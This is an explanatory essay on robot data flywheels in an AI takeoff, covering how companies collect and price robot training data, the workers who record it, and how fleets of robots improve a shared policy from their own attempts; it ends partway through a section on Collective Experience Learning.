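# Robot Data Flywheels in an AI Takeoff

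## The argument that robot fleets could train themselves

A robot data flywheel is a loop in which robots record their work, engineers train the robots' control program on the recordings, and the improved program makes the robots useful in more places, where they record more. Several companies that make robots for factories, warehouses and homes say they are building one. The loop also matters to people who forecast AI progress because robots can help manufacture more robots. If both processes run at once, growth in the number of robots and improvements in their skill might speed each other up.

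### The missing stock of robot data

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns by predicting text. Its developers give it part of a passage, have it predict what comes next, and adjust its internal numbers to reduce the error. Any passage will do, and people had already put an enormous amount of writing online for other reasons. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) reports that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). It also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text exist.

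A robot has to learn which movement to make for a given set of camera and joint-sensor readings, so a training example pairs those readings with the motor commands that came next. Hardly anyone had a reason to keep such records before robot learning existed. Video of people doing chores is plentiful, but a clip of someone folding a shirt doesn't record motor commands or how hard the fingers press. When Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, announced a data-collection drive in *Project Go-Big*, it wrote that there is no "YouTube for robot behaviors".

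The traditional way to make the missing records is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through the task while a computer stores the camera images and joint positions. The data fit the robot exactly because they come from it. But every hour of recording requires a robot and an operator, and Potter understands that only a fraction of the resulting data is usable for training.

*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, cites the roboticist Ken Goldberg's estimate that the largest teleoperation datasets contain about one year of robot experience, while a person would need about 100,000 years to take in the text and images used to train a vision-language model. Some companies have more robot data than that. According to the monograph, the start-up Generalist AI has reported over 270,000 hours of manipulation data, or about 31 years of nonstop recording, but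 100,000 years is still roughly 3,000 times as long.

A fleet of 100,000 robots running day and night would log 100,000 robot-years in one calendar year, which could help close the gap. But the flywheel also needs those robots to do varied work under a program that can learn from it. Factories have had robots in such numbers for decades, and *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) puts the current output of robotic arms at about 570,000 a year. Most industrial arms, however, repeat motions that an engineer programmed, in a space laid out to prevent anything unexpected, and a million repetitions of one weld teach a model little beyond that weld.

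### How a robot learns from experience

Roboticists call that program a policy. It turns what the robot senses into what the robot does next. A robot foundation model is a large model that developers train on many tasks, and often on many robot bodies, before adapting it to particular jobs. One that takes in images and instructions and outputs movements is a vision-language-action model, or VLA.

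Imitation learning trains a model on recorded demonstrations until its predicted movements match the demonstrator's. In reinforcement learning, the robot makes its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the actions behind the high scores more likely. Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025), a post by a company that builds robot foundation models, compares training a robot to learning to assemble boxes, in which a teacher demonstrates and then coaches the learner through mistakes before the learner practises alone. People coach a robot through interventions, taking over when it is failing and so recording a correction.

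The training method determines how much human labour a flywheel needs for each hour of data. A fleet that learns only from demonstrations can't gather examples faster than its operators can give them. Reinforcement learning lets robots learn from their own attempts, including failures, but something has to judge whether each attempt worked. *Physical AI* finds that flywheels have worked best where that judgement is easy, as in grasping, where a robot can detect for itself whether it is holding the object.

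The monograph describes an imaginary fleet of robots that opens drawers in office kitchens. At one site the pulls keep stalling because the drawers have a soft-close damper that the robots' training never covered. The fleet uploads data from every operator takeover and every pull with an unusual force profile, along with a small sample of routine successes. Engineers turn the takeovers into demonstrations of recovery, retrain the policy, and correct the drawer in their simulation. They then test the new policy against the old one on drawers that neither has trained on, at the failing site and elsewhere, and release it only if it does better.

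### The argument and its premises

"AI takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, with AI systems doing much of the work of improving AI. The mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1965, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later defined a fast takeoff as one that lasts minutes, hours or days. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) think a takeoff that short is very unlikely, because computing power is limited and training a new leading model takes about three months. In *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours sorts current opinion into two camps. One expects an explosion in AI research lasting 3 to 12 months, with industry following. The other expects a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years, driven mostly by chips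 and robots from the beginning.

Both camps arrive at a world with plenty of machine thinking and too few hands. The hoped-for (or feared) remedy is an industrial explosion, meaning accelerating growth of physical production once machines can do the work of making more machines. Robot fleets that train themselves enter the story here, and the argument for them has five premises:

1. AI systems can direct robots well enough to do some useful physical work.
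2. Part of that work is making robots, along with the components, factories and power plants they need, so a larger stock of robots can produce robots faster.
3. Each robot at work sends back a record of what it sensed, what it did and how things turned out.
4. Training on those records improves the policy that the whole fleet shares.
5. The better policy opens jobs that robots could not do before, including jobs in robot-making, so more robots go to work.

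If all five hold strongly enough, numbers and skill compound.

The word "some" in the opening premise is important because the flywheel matters more the more physical skill AI still lacks when it becomes good at thinking. If AI could control a robot body as well as a person controls their own from the first day, robots could start building robots at once, and AI would have little left to learn from their recordings. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from an institute in Oxford, assumes this when it estimates how fast robots could multiply. If robots start out clumsy, factories have to wait for them to become skilled, and the speed of learning from experience may determine how fast everything else happens.

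### Two loops that can run apart

The premises contain two separate loops. In the learning loop, robots' experience makes robots more capable. In the replication loop, robots and automated factories make more robots and factories.

Robot fleets can learn without replicating themselves, since robots built by human workers in an ordinary factory supply data just as well. Physical Intelligence reports that adding data from its partner Weave, a robot company, to its model's early training cut missed grasps by 42% and interventions by 50%. Experiments on shared learning have also grown beyond a handful of robots. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used up to 96.

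Replication can likewise go on without learning. If every robot ran a fixed policy that was good enough for factory work and never updated, twice as many robots could still build twice as many robots. The stock would keep doubling at a steady pace until materials, energy or demand ran short. In Forethought's account, growth speeds up beyond that pace because robots become cheaper to make as production accumulates, which economists call an experience curve. "Experience" here means experience in manufacturing, not recordings from robots' cameras.

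The loops reinforce each other because new robots add hours of data, and new skills let robots take over factory jobs that people still do. Either link could be weak. A thousand more robots on the same assembly step may add very little variety to the data, and a policy that gets better at folding towels may not help robots make gearboxes.

Writers on the industrial explosion have mostly analysed replication. Forethought estimates an initial doubling time on the order of a year, and mentions the cost of physical data mainly as a reason for a late start. 80,000 Hours describes the loop as robots earning revenue that buys more robots. Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* works from production costs. Denain and Rivière note that capable humanoids could help assemble robots and generate training data, but set both loops aside to study production with human workers. An exception is Inference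 Magazine's *And then we get the robots*, which discusses the shortage of varied robot data and points out that reinforcement learning costs far more with robots than with text.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) offers an answer to the data question that would make the flywheel largely unnecessary. It predicts that AI researchers inside data centres will invent learning methods that need no more examples than a person does. In each occupation, 1,000 people could then supply 300 years of experience by recording their screens and wearing head cameras for four months. The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends on a learning algorithm that doesn't exist yet, and head cameras don't record the forces that matter in much manual work.

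### What companies mean by "flywheel"

Robotics companies took the word "flywheel", their name for the learning loop, from management writing. In *The Flywheel Effect*, Collins compares building a great company to pushing a huge metal disk, turn after turn, until it gathers momentum. Amazon adopted the idea in 2001, according to Collins's *Turning the Flywheel* (2019). The diagram of Amazon's version in *Turning the Flywheel Graphics for Audiobook Listeners* (2019) runs from lower prices to more customer visits, then to more outside sellers, a larger store with wider distribution, and more revenue per unit of fixed cost, which pays for lower prices again. Unlike the robotics loop, this one involves no data or learning.

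*Contracting, Pricing, and Data Collection Under the AI Flywheel Effect*, an article on the economics of machine learning products, defines the effect as a cycle in which adoption brings in user data, the data improve the product, and the better product is adopted more widely. Robots fit this definition if "user data" means records of physical work. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) describes a fleet of robots that share one policy, pool their experience to improve it, and return to work with the new version. 1X, another humanoid maker, used the heading "The Flywheel Toward Self-Teaching Robots" for its account of a robot that collects its own data.

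Company statements are weak evidence that robot fleets already improve by training on their own data. Figure calls each robot leaving its factory "a data-collection engine" and says that its capabilities are growing with fleet size. But the new capability it presents in the same post is walking on stairs using cameras, which it trained in simulation and put on the robots with no real-world fine-tuning. The larger fleet did expose faults that had not appeared in a smaller one, but this helped engineers make the robots more robust rather than improving a policy through training on the fleet's experience.

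### Why physical loops lag behind software

Davidson and colleagues compare how long three feedback loops take to complete one cycle. When AI improves AI software, the main delay is training a new model, which takes about three months, though smaller refinements take much less time. When AI designs better chips, manufacturers need many months to start production and make a useful number of them. When robots build chip factories, a cycle takes years. They also expect the software loop to come first because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can observe their own workflows and generate the data they need. Chip production involves physical tasks throughout the supply chain, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly compared with other areas of AI.

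Leaving aside obstacles such as regulation, they give the software loop roughly even odds of accelerating on its own. They give the chip-production loop about 80%, even though it is slower, because twice as many robots can build about twice as much.

Forethought applies the same reasoning to industry in general. A company can run millions of copies of a trained AI at once, but manufacturing millions of humanoid robots would take years even with a perfected design. Forethought also guesses that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, compared with about two years for AI chip performance per dollar and a year or less for algorithms. Those ranges overlap, so the manufacturing delay is the stronger of the two reasons.

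The learning loop doesn't fit neatly into this scheme because half of it is software. Figure says it can send a new behaviour to its entire fleet simultaneously. The other half, gathering experience, is physical, but it gets faster as the fleet grows, whereas a chip factory doesn't get built faster because others are under construction. Suppose engineers want 100 examples of a failure that happens once in 10,000 attempts. They need about a million attempts, which would take almost three years for one robot making 1,000 attempts a day and one day for a thousand such robots.

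Davidson and colleagues concede in an appendix that data from physical experiments would have some of the longest delays in the software loop and could be modeled as a separate loop. They don't model it separately, partly because they think physical data drives only a small part of AI progress and partly because they expect the faster parts of the loop to help shorten the slower ones. The first reason is plausible for models that write code, but physical data may be the main input for models that move objects. For those models, the argument depends on whether more capable AI can speed up data collection.

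### The quantities that decide the matter

The argument depends first on how much experience a developer must buy or simulate to get past the cold start, when robots are too unreliable to deploy and therefore produce no deployment data. It then depends on how much the robots improve with each round of fleet experience. Researchers often describe such gains with a power law, in which error is proportional to data raised to the power −α. Halving the failure rate takes four times the data if the data exponent α is 0.5, and about a thousand times the data if α is 0.1. The amount of useful data is what the fleet collects multiplied by the useful fraction, which is the share of recorded robot hours that improves the model.

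Replication depends on the robot doubling time and on how far costs fall with each doubling of cumulative production. Whether the extra robots are used depends on the failure rate that customers and regulators will accept, and on how much work there is for robots at the price charged. Advanced AI could change nearly all of these factors, for example by learning more from each hour of robot operation or by replacing real hours with simulated ones. At any given time, the scarcest input limits the whole process, and more of the others would not help until that shortage eases.

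*Physical AI* observes that most published scaling curves for robot learning plot performance against demonstrations, hours, frames or tokens. Few relate a robot's capabilities to the total real-world interaction, simulation and human effort that produced them, which would show whether a flywheel is improving the system.

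## Collecting training data before robots are useful

A warehouse manager won't keep a robot that drops every third parcel, and once the robot is removed, it stops collecting the data it needs to improve. Xi Yue, a co-founder of the Chinese robot maker Robotera, described this cold-start problem in *具身智能数据“狂飙”，但还未完全实现模型验证* (2026), an article from the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经). Some companies will run a trial, but one or two robots can't gather enough data to matter, and customers won't really commit until the robots have some ability.

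Developers therefore have to pay for their first training data. They can have people control robots, give people instruments to hold or wear while they work, or film people doing ordinary jobs. They can also sell a robot that does only some of its work alone and have remote staff do the rest. The hourly prices below come from articles by two Chinese journalists, *具身数采隐性账本高昂* (喻, 2026) and *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026). Most of the equipment costs come from *AoE* (2026), a workshop paper on collecting video with ordinary phones. A dollar is worth a little under 7 yuan.

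| Method | What it records | What it misses | Price of an hour | Equipment per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teleoperated robot | The robot's camera images, joint positions and motor commands | Touch, in most set-ups; movement at a natural speed | 500–1,000 yuan | Over $50,000 |
| Handheld gripper or sensor gloves | Images, and the path of the gripper or fingers | The robot's arm and motor commands; usually force | 100–300 yuan | $300–800 for a gripper, over $2,000 for gloves or a headset |
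| First-person video | Hands and objects as the worker sees them | Force, touch, exact finger positions and the robot's whole body | 40–50 yuan to record, about as much again to process | Under $20 plus a phone |
| Customer's robot with a remote helper | The same as teleoperation, in a real home | Touch, in most set-ups; any home whose owner hasn't bought one | No market price | About $20,000, which the customer pays |

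The table makes video look a little cheaper than it is, because the video figure is the lowest production cost anyone quoted, while the two figures above it are selling prices.

### Teleoperation at the Beijing centre

The Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics runs one of China's better-documented data collection sites. The site covers nearly 6,000 square metres and has more than 150 robots working in over 30 mock settings, including homes, shops and factories, according to *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads* (Zhang, 2026).

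In the kitchen, an operator steers a robot's gripper to pick up a cloth and wipe the stove, then repeats the action several times. Each repetition may take less than a minute. A shift lasts about eight hours, but the operator records for only about six because of the time spent setting out props and tidying up. After three rounds of quality checks, three or four of those hours are usable. Software does most of the checking overnight, and customers can have the data the next day.

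第一财经 reports that the centre has the capacity to produce 180,000 hours of data a year. At 3.5 usable hours a day and 250 days a year, 150 robots would supply about 131,000 hours, so the figure probably includes the centre's hundred or so sets of equipment for recording people without a robot. Outside customers, who now use more than 70% of the centre's capacity, had received nearly 30,000 hours by September 2026.

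Getting even three usable hours from a robot in a day may be unusual. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs*, a July 2026 analysis in the newsletter Inside China's Machine, estimates the yield at a data factory run by AgiBot, a large Chinese humanoid maker. A visiting reporter saw one station, a mock drinks shop, record about 200 clips in a day. At AgiBot's average of 10.7 seconds per clip, that is 36 minutes of data. The whole factory collected a little over a million clips in its first nine months, which is less than seven minutes per robot per day if it had 100 robots throughout. That lower figure may be too low, because it relies on a round number from an interview and includes the factory's start-up period. Still, seven minutes is only one-thirtieth of three and a half hours, and the gap matters because robots lose value every day whether or not anyone uses them.

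The newsletter puts operators' wages at 21 to 26 yuan an hour and takes the price of a robot, 308,100 yuan, from a manufacturer's stock-market filing. If the robot lasts three years, it costs 281 yuan a day. Wages and depreciation then come to 740 to 890 yuan per usable hour at AgiBot's drinks-shop station, and about 4,000 to 4,800 yuan at the factory's average yield. At Beijing's yield, the same wages and robot would cost about 130 to 140 yuan per usable hour. The data sell for 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour, so a centre could make a good profit or lose money on every hour depending on its yield, which few centres publish.

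Better organisation can increase the amount of data collected, but it can't reduce the number of people needed per robot. AgiBot assigns at least one operator to each robot, and for some tasks a second person resets the scene.

Teleoperation records the robot's movements exactly, but those movements are often clumsy. Potter notes that operators often can't feel what the gripper is touching, which makes it hard to record good examples of delicate work. He also mentions accidents in which operators forgot they were connected to a robot and moved too suddenly for it. Generalist AI says that delays and poor visibility also make teleoperated movements slow.

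A model trained to imitate slow movements will be slow too. Huang Yongtao, chief data scientist at a robotics company in the Ant Group, gave an example at a meeting that 喻 attended. His operators were recording a simple task, picking up parcels, but each did it differently and some hesitated. The robot trained on these recordings also hesitated and sometimes stopped halfway through a reach. The team fixed this by having its fastest operator record a few hundred new examples.

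### Recording people instead of robots

A person can also do the job without a robot. Often they hold a gripper like the robot's with a camera attached, and software reconstructs the gripper's path from the images. The person feels the object through the tool and can work at close to normal speed. But the recording contains no robot arm, so the developer has to find joint movements that would take a robot's gripper along the same path, and sometimes there are none. Gloves leave the fingers free, but the developer then has to convert the movements of five human fingers into movements of whatever hand the robot has.

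Generalist AI has the best evidence that developers can overcome this. The company announced a model called GEN-1 in April 2026 and said that its initial training used only recordings from cheap devices that people wore while working, with no robot data. The company then added about an hour of robot data for each task. GEN-1 succeeded 99% of the time on average at servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. The average success rate was 64% for the company's previous model, GEN-0, and 19% for a version of GEN-0 without the initial training.

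The jump from 19% to 64% is more informative than GEN-1's further gain, because the two versions differ only in whether they had learned from recordings of people. GEN-1 also had more computing power and new training methods, including practice on the robot, so its gain can't be attributed to data alone. The company also chose the tasks, and it says others it tried did not reach 99%. Even so, if an hour on the robot is enough to complete the training, most of the experience needed to get past the cold start doesn't have to come from robots.

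First-person video is even cheaper because the worker needs only a camera on the head or chest. The video doesn't record motor commands, so some developers estimate hand positions in each frame and convert them into robot movements. *AoE* instead uses a model that learns how a task should unfold by predicting a compressed description of what later frames will show, which requires no hand estimates. A smaller set of teleoperated examples then teaches the model which commands make that happen.

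In November 2026, Nvidia tested how useful such video is with GR00T 2, a robot foundation model trained on over 400,000 hours of it, along with data from handheld grippers and teleoperated robots. 易 reports that as Nvidia increased the share of the video used in training from none to all, the robot's average progress through 72 tasks rose from 50% to 70%. That is a real gain, though a robot can make progress on a task without finishing it. The missing sense of touch probably matters most in work like sewing, where a seamstress adjusts her pressure by feel.

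The cost of training-ready video is also uncertain. Someone has to cut the footage into separate actions and describe each one. At the meeting 喻 covered, Li Yonglu, a robotics researcher at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, said this processing costs about as much as recording. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) cites an unnamed expert who put processing at 500 to 700 yuan an hour and recording at about 100 yuan. The two may have had different products in mind, since some buyers want raw footage and others want exact hand movements. At the higher figure, video costs as much as teleoperation.

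### Selling the robot before it is ready

1X offers its humanoid robot, NEO, to households for $20,000. The Robot Report explains that owners can schedule a 1X employee to do chores NEO hasn't learned by controlling the robot remotely, which also records an example for training. Ynetnews' *NEO* reports that the company's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has said remote operators will do the more complex chores at launch. 1X planned to deliver the robot by December 2026 but had not specified which functions would be fully autonomous, according to OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026*.

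Collecting data this way is attractive because the customer has paid for the robot, so the company's main extra cost per hour is the operator's wage. Real homes also have the disorder that mock kitchens don't. Zhang Yufeng, who runs a Chinese robotics company, told 第一财经 that data factories lack this randomness and that their operators work slowly because they have no production targets to meet.

The arrangement needs customers who will pay for an unfinished product and let a stranger see into their home. 1X offers no-go zones and can blur people's faces. These measures protect privacy but exclude some useful data, since the robot can't learn to tidy a room it never enters.

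### Ten million hours

Generalist AI had 270,000 hours of data in November 2025 and was adding over 10,000 hours a week, according to the company's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. By April 2026 it had over half a million hours. That works out to an average of a little over 10,000 hours a week, about the rate the company had announced, though it had said the rate was rising.

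Chinese collections have grown faster. In August 2026 Mifeng, AgiBot's data subsidiary, announced that it had collected more than a million hours of data without using robots, covering over 500 kinds of tasks. The online retailer JD.com plans to record ten million hours within two years with up to 600,000 people. According to 易, the American company Figure launched an app in August that pays people to film their chores, and by October it had received 37.5 million videos from 112 countries.

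Data from actual robots are much scarcer. AgiBot's open dataset contains about a million recordings, but *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* points out that they total only 2,976 hours. Estimates of the world's supply depend heavily on what the estimator counts. The brokerage GF Securities, which Zhang cites, thinks a model good enough for practical use needs at least ten million hours and that the world has less than 5% of that. Mifeng's collection alone would be twice that supply, so the brokerage must be leaving out most recordings made without robots or using older numbers. Mifeng's chief executive, who sells data and so has a reason to estimate high, has put the requirement at about 100 million hours.

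Suppose a developer wanted to collect all of GF's ten million hours by teleoperation. At the Beijing centre's rate of 3.5 usable hours a day, an operator working 250 days a year would produce 875 hours, so the job would take about 11,400 operator-years. *数据“采矿人”的兴起和物理AI“淘金”的降本博弈* (董, 2026) reports that one Chinese company advertises collection jobs at 8,000 to 12,000 yuan a month. At that pay, wages would total 1.1 to 1.6 billion yuan, or roughly $165 million to $250 million. To finish in a year on single shifts, the developer would also need 11,400 robots, which would cost 3.5 billion yuan at 308,100 yuan each. Buying the same hours on the market would cost 5 to 10 billion yuan.

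A large technology company could afford any of these sums. But the estimate is very sensitive to yield. At the yield of AgiBot's drinks-shop station, 36 minutes a day, collecting the same ten million hours would take about 67,000 operator-years.

Li warned that developers may run out of money before they can use the data they have collected. He repeated an industry estimate that training on an hour of usable data costs 10 to 20 times as much as the data itself. By that estimate, ten million hours at 500 yuan each would need another 50 to 100 billion yuan of computing. The multiple is a rule of thumb, and I expect it varies a great deal between companies.

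The people who run the collection centres share some of this doubt. Xia Hualin, who heads the Beijing site and hopes to build a million-hour dataset there, told 第一财经 that nobody yet knows whether training on that much data will produce a good model, and that the question can be settled only in real workplaces. Alan Fern, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, told Rest of World that the approach is "very unproven". Generalist AI has fitted a scaling law to its own data, but it also found that quality and diversity matter more than volume.

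Companies that collect robot data tend to supply too little variety. Once a team has found a site and set up its equipment, each further hour of the same work costs little to record, so the team has an incentive to keep recording there. The engineers who train the model, however, would rather have data from a new task in a new place. Li described this conflict of interest at the Shanghai meeting and said that his group now collects data in small batches, testing how each one affects the model before deciding what to record next.

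### The people in the recordings

China's labour ministry recognised "robot data collector" as an official occupation in September 2026. One intern at a Shanghai data factory told 董 that he earns 4,000 to 5,000 yuan a month and spends about 11 hours a day on site to meet a target of five recorded hours. He needs a rest after each half hour of recording, and the network sometimes fails. For 虎嗅's *给机器人打工了一天，我们体验上了AI时代最魔幻的工作* (2026), a young office worker tried a day of teleoperation that ran from 9 a.m. to 6:30 p.m. and paid 200 to 250 yuan. The employer asked for no qualifications but checked that applicants' hands would fit the standard gloves, and collected everyone's phones at the door.

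People who record at home earn less than the advertised rates. Mifeng's crowdsourcing platform advertised 45 yuan an hour, but when the reporter 易 tried it, the basic rate was 20 yuan and the rest was a bonus for recording enough in a day. The platform pays only for footage that passes review. 易 earned less than 10 yuan for half an hour of wiping tables and similar chores, and renting the camera costs 19 to 39 yuan a day.

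Unlike these workers, some factory workers don't fully know what they are recording or why. The India Forum's *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* (2026) reports that managers in a garment factory near Delhi told tailors that head cameras would show clients the quality of their work and bring in more orders. The tailors doubted this, so they opened the cameras, played the memory cards on their phones and found that the cameras had recorded their voices as well as their hands. A Guardian investigation, summarised in GoodElectronics' *Indian factory workers raise concerns over AI data collection and automation*, found that factories received payment for such recordings while many workers didn't fully know how buyers would use them.

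Newslaundry's *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (2026) reports that recruiters told market traders the footage would train robots, and told several that those robots might eventually do their jobs. But the traders had no written contracts, and some said the payment terms changed within days, according to Kava's *In a Bengaluru market, vendors hired to train AI systems*.

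*AoE* describes a more careful procedure, in which an app lets people review their clips, cut out anything private and choose what to upload. Uploading, however, transfers all intellectual property rights in the video to the platform. A factory worker whose employer owns the camera can't review the footage this way, and neither can customers or colleagues who walk past.

### How good a robot has to be

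Xi proposes solving the cold start by getting a robot to "70 points" before deployment, then letting it improve to 90 or 100 through real work. Generalist AI sets a higher bar, describing 99% success as production level; its earlier model succeeded 64% of the time. Considering the cost of human help makes the two standards easier to reconcile.

Suppose a robot makes 30 attempts an hour and a remote helper needs three minutes to fix each failure. With a failure rate of 36%, the helper spends about 32 minutes an hour on that one robot, so the customer saves less than half of one worker's time. At 10%, the helper spends nine minutes and could in principle look after six robots. At 1%, the helper spends less than a minute and could cover dozens of robots, although failures sometimes coincide, which lowers the number.

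For work in which a mistake loses only a few minutes, the cold start probably ends at around 90% success, if help is quick and cheap. Where nobody can step in, or where a failed attempt breaks something valuable, even 99% may not be enough. The threshold applies to each job separately, so a company can be past it in parcel sorting and far from it in laundry. Xi says Robotera's robots were not very accurate on their first day with one courier company but improved markedly afterwards. Moving from the trial towards larger numbers took several months, and he expects similar sites might eventually take only weeks.

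## Turning a working fleet's experience into a better policy

Once robots are reliable enough to keep on the job, someone has to turn their recordings into a better policy. The best-documented effort is a one-day run in which 96 robots practised packing a phone into its retail box. *Learning from Fleet Experience*, released in October 2026 by researchers at Tsinghua University, AgiBot and the computing company Infinigence AI, describes the run in enough detail to follow a single packing attempt through the whole cycle.

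### The path of one attempt

The robot has to put a manual, a cable, a charger, a phone case and the phone into the box and close the lid, which takes two to three minutes. It sends camera images and joint positions to servers in a data centre, which run the policy and return about a second of movement at a time. The full recording, about 1.6 gigabytes, stays at the robot's site until the attempt ends and a person marks the attempt as a success or a failure. It then goes to the data centre while an operator resets the box and its contents.

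Software in the data centre chooses which parts of the recordings to train on, and the servers adjust the shared policy. The robots switch to the new version every 500 training steps, without waiting for one another. When the researchers replayed the day's timings under a rule that every robot had to finish an attempt before each update, the fleet completed only a third as many attempts.

The software half of the cycle is quick. In a similar system with 16 robots, *Learning While Deploying* measured a median of 41 seconds from the end of an attempt until its recording was available for training, and 38 seconds for a new policy to reach the robots. But more frequent updates don't always produce a better policy. With 16 robots packing phones, updating every 500 steps produced a policy that succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with 75% for every 100 steps and 80% for every 1,500. The researchers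 suggest that very frequent updates leave too little experience from each version of the policy.

In both experiments, new versions of the policy went straight to the robots, and the researchers tested the policy at the end. That's reasonable in a laboratory, where a bad update spoils a few attempts. A company with robots in customers' kitchens would want to test each version before release, especially since *Learning While Deploying* acknowledges that its method doesn't explicitly account for safety.

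### What successes, failures and corrections can teach

A successful attempt supplies movements to copy, although some may not be worth copying, since a robot can fumble a lid twice before getting it on. A failed attempt shows that something went wrong, but not when, or what the robot should have done instead. A human correction shows what to do in the situations that the robot's own mistakes create. Ordinary demonstrations rarely cover these situations because skilled operators rarely get into them.

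Corrections also have weaknesses. Physical Intelligence notes that taking over disrupts the task, that even experts intervene inconsistently, and that interventions can't improve subtle qualities such as overall speed. The phone-packing team discarded the first moments of every takeover because operators tended to hesitate or move abruptly at first.

Learning from one person's corrections on one robot can even make a policy much worse. In another of the team's tasks, assembling a stool, the policy succeeded 63.3% of the time after training on demonstrations and 1.7% after further training on corrections from a single robot. The researchers suspect that it had adapted to one workstation and one operator's habits. Corrections from several robots worked much better, but adding more robots soon stopped helping much. With sixteen robots instead of eight, the success rate rose only from 65% to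 67.5% on phone packing and fell from 80% to 63.3% on stool assembly.

Plain imitation can't use failures, because copying them would teach the robot to fail. That can mean discarding a lot of data. *Learning While Deploying* started with 652.5 hours of recordings, about 35% of which were unsuccessful, including 188 hours in which people deliberately explored how the tasks could go wrong.

Failures also show where a policy needs practice. In one test with 16 phone-packing robots, the starting policy succeeded 79.2% of the time. Training it on the robots' own successes, all weighted equally, lowered the rate to 64.2%. When the team used failures to decide which parts of those successes to emphasize in training, the rate reached 86.7%.

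### Scoring movements with RECAP

In November 2025, Physical Intelligence released RECAP, a method that makes some use of every attempt, good or bad. A person first marks each attempt as a success or failure. A second model, called a value function, then learns to predict from the camera images how many more steps the robot needs to finish. For attempts that end in failure, it learns to predict a large penalty instead.

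The value V is the expected number of remaining steps with a minus sign in front, so higher is better. To judge a stretch of N steps, the software compares the value before and after it:

advantage = V(after) − V(before) − N

Suppose the value function predicts that the robot needs 100 more steps, so V is −100. Thirty steps later, it predicts only 50 more. The advantage is −50 + 100 − 30 = 20, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of the original prediction. If the robot had dropped something and the new prediction were 90 more steps, the advantage would be −20. A single attempt can contain stretches with positive advantage and stretches with negative advantage, so a failed attempt may still contribute some good movements.

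The policy trains on all the recordings, with each example labelled favourable if its advantage was above a threshold for that task. Human corrections always get the favourable label. When the robot is working, the software always supplies the favourable label, which steers the policy towards movements that went better than expected.

Physical Intelligence tested RECAP on a pair of robot arms, starting from a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The arms had 200 seconds to fold a T-shirt or shorts, 200 seconds to make a double espresso on a commercial machine, and 600 seconds to fold, label and stack a cardboard box. In the hardest laundry task, they learned to fold 11 types of clothing, and the company tested them on button-up shirts with a limit of 500 seconds.

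Adding the robots' own experience more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on button-up shirts and espresso. Most of the doubling must have come from speed. Halving a 30% failure rate, for example, raises the success rate from 70% to 85%, which by itself would increase successes per hour by only about a fifth. Success rates were around 90% or higher on every task except button-up shirts.

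These gains took surprisingly little data. For T-shirts and shorts, four robots made 300 attempts in each of two rounds, with no corrections, and hourly output rose by 50%. For boxes, each round had 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with human help. Output fell after the first round but was twice its original level after the second. In a separate test, the company used two rounds of 600 attempts to stop a policy from folding a shirt with the collar facing down, and the resulting policy succeeded 97% of the time.

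Physical Intelligence also ran the espresso robot for 13 hours straight and used the box robot to make packaging for a real factory. The company doesn't report failure counts for those longer runs, so they are better evidence of endurance than of reliability.

### Sixteen robots with one policy

RECAP alternates between collecting a batch of attempts and retraining. An AgiBot system called SOP removed the pause for retraining by connecting a fleet to a central trainer, so robots could upload recordings and receive new policies while they kept working. *Learning While Deploying*, which came out in May 2026 and shares several researchers with SOP, added a form of reinforcement learning that can learn from failures.

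In this method, the only reward is a 1 at the end of a successful attempt. Training passes credit backwards, first to the situations that tend to come just before success, then to the situations that lead to those. The same situation can turn out well or badly depending on what the robot does next, so the value model predicts a range of outcomes rather than an average, which would hide a rare but repeatable good move among mediocre ones. Software then calculates which small changes to a movement would raise its predicted score and adjusts the policy to make them.

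The fleet had 16 two-armed robots. Four restocked groceries in mock shops, three made tea, three made fruit juice, three mixed cocktails and three packed shoes. They practised for four hours, or about 60 robot-hours, with people stepping in when needed. The average score across eight tasks was 95%, compared with 76% for a policy trained only on demonstrations.

More than half of that improvement came from training on the stored recordings, including the failures, which brought the score to 88% before the fleet started practising. The fleet's own experience then added seven points. On the four longer tasks, it added twelve, raising the score from 79% to 91%.

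The 95% also combines two measures. For groceries, the measure is the share of attempts that succeeded completely. For the longer jobs, evaluators divided each attempt into five to eight steps and gave each step full marks, half marks for a retry or minor flaw, or zero. An average of 91% could therefore mean the robot finished every drink, with some retries or minor flaws. But if all the lost marks came from failed steps, and the failures were independent, the robot would complete a six-step drink only 57% of the time (0.91⁶).

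### Letting failures choose the lessons

The phone-packing team's approach, Collective Experience Learning, uses each failure to look up relevant successes instead of relying on a value function.

When a robot fails, the software takes up to three seconds from near the end of the recording, leaving out the last third of a second because it may show only the aftermath. It summarises the camera images and joint positions in each frame, then searches the fleet's successful attempts for similar stretches that unfold in the same order, allowing for some difference in speed. It keeps the ten closest matches, each from a different attempt, and adds one second of movement before and after each. Without those added seconds, success with 16 robots was 57.5% instead of 86.7%.

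The movements in the matching stretches then come up more often in training. Each short sequence of movements has a weight that determines how often the policy practises it, and every search updates the weight:

new weight = 0.88 × old weight + overlap with the matches

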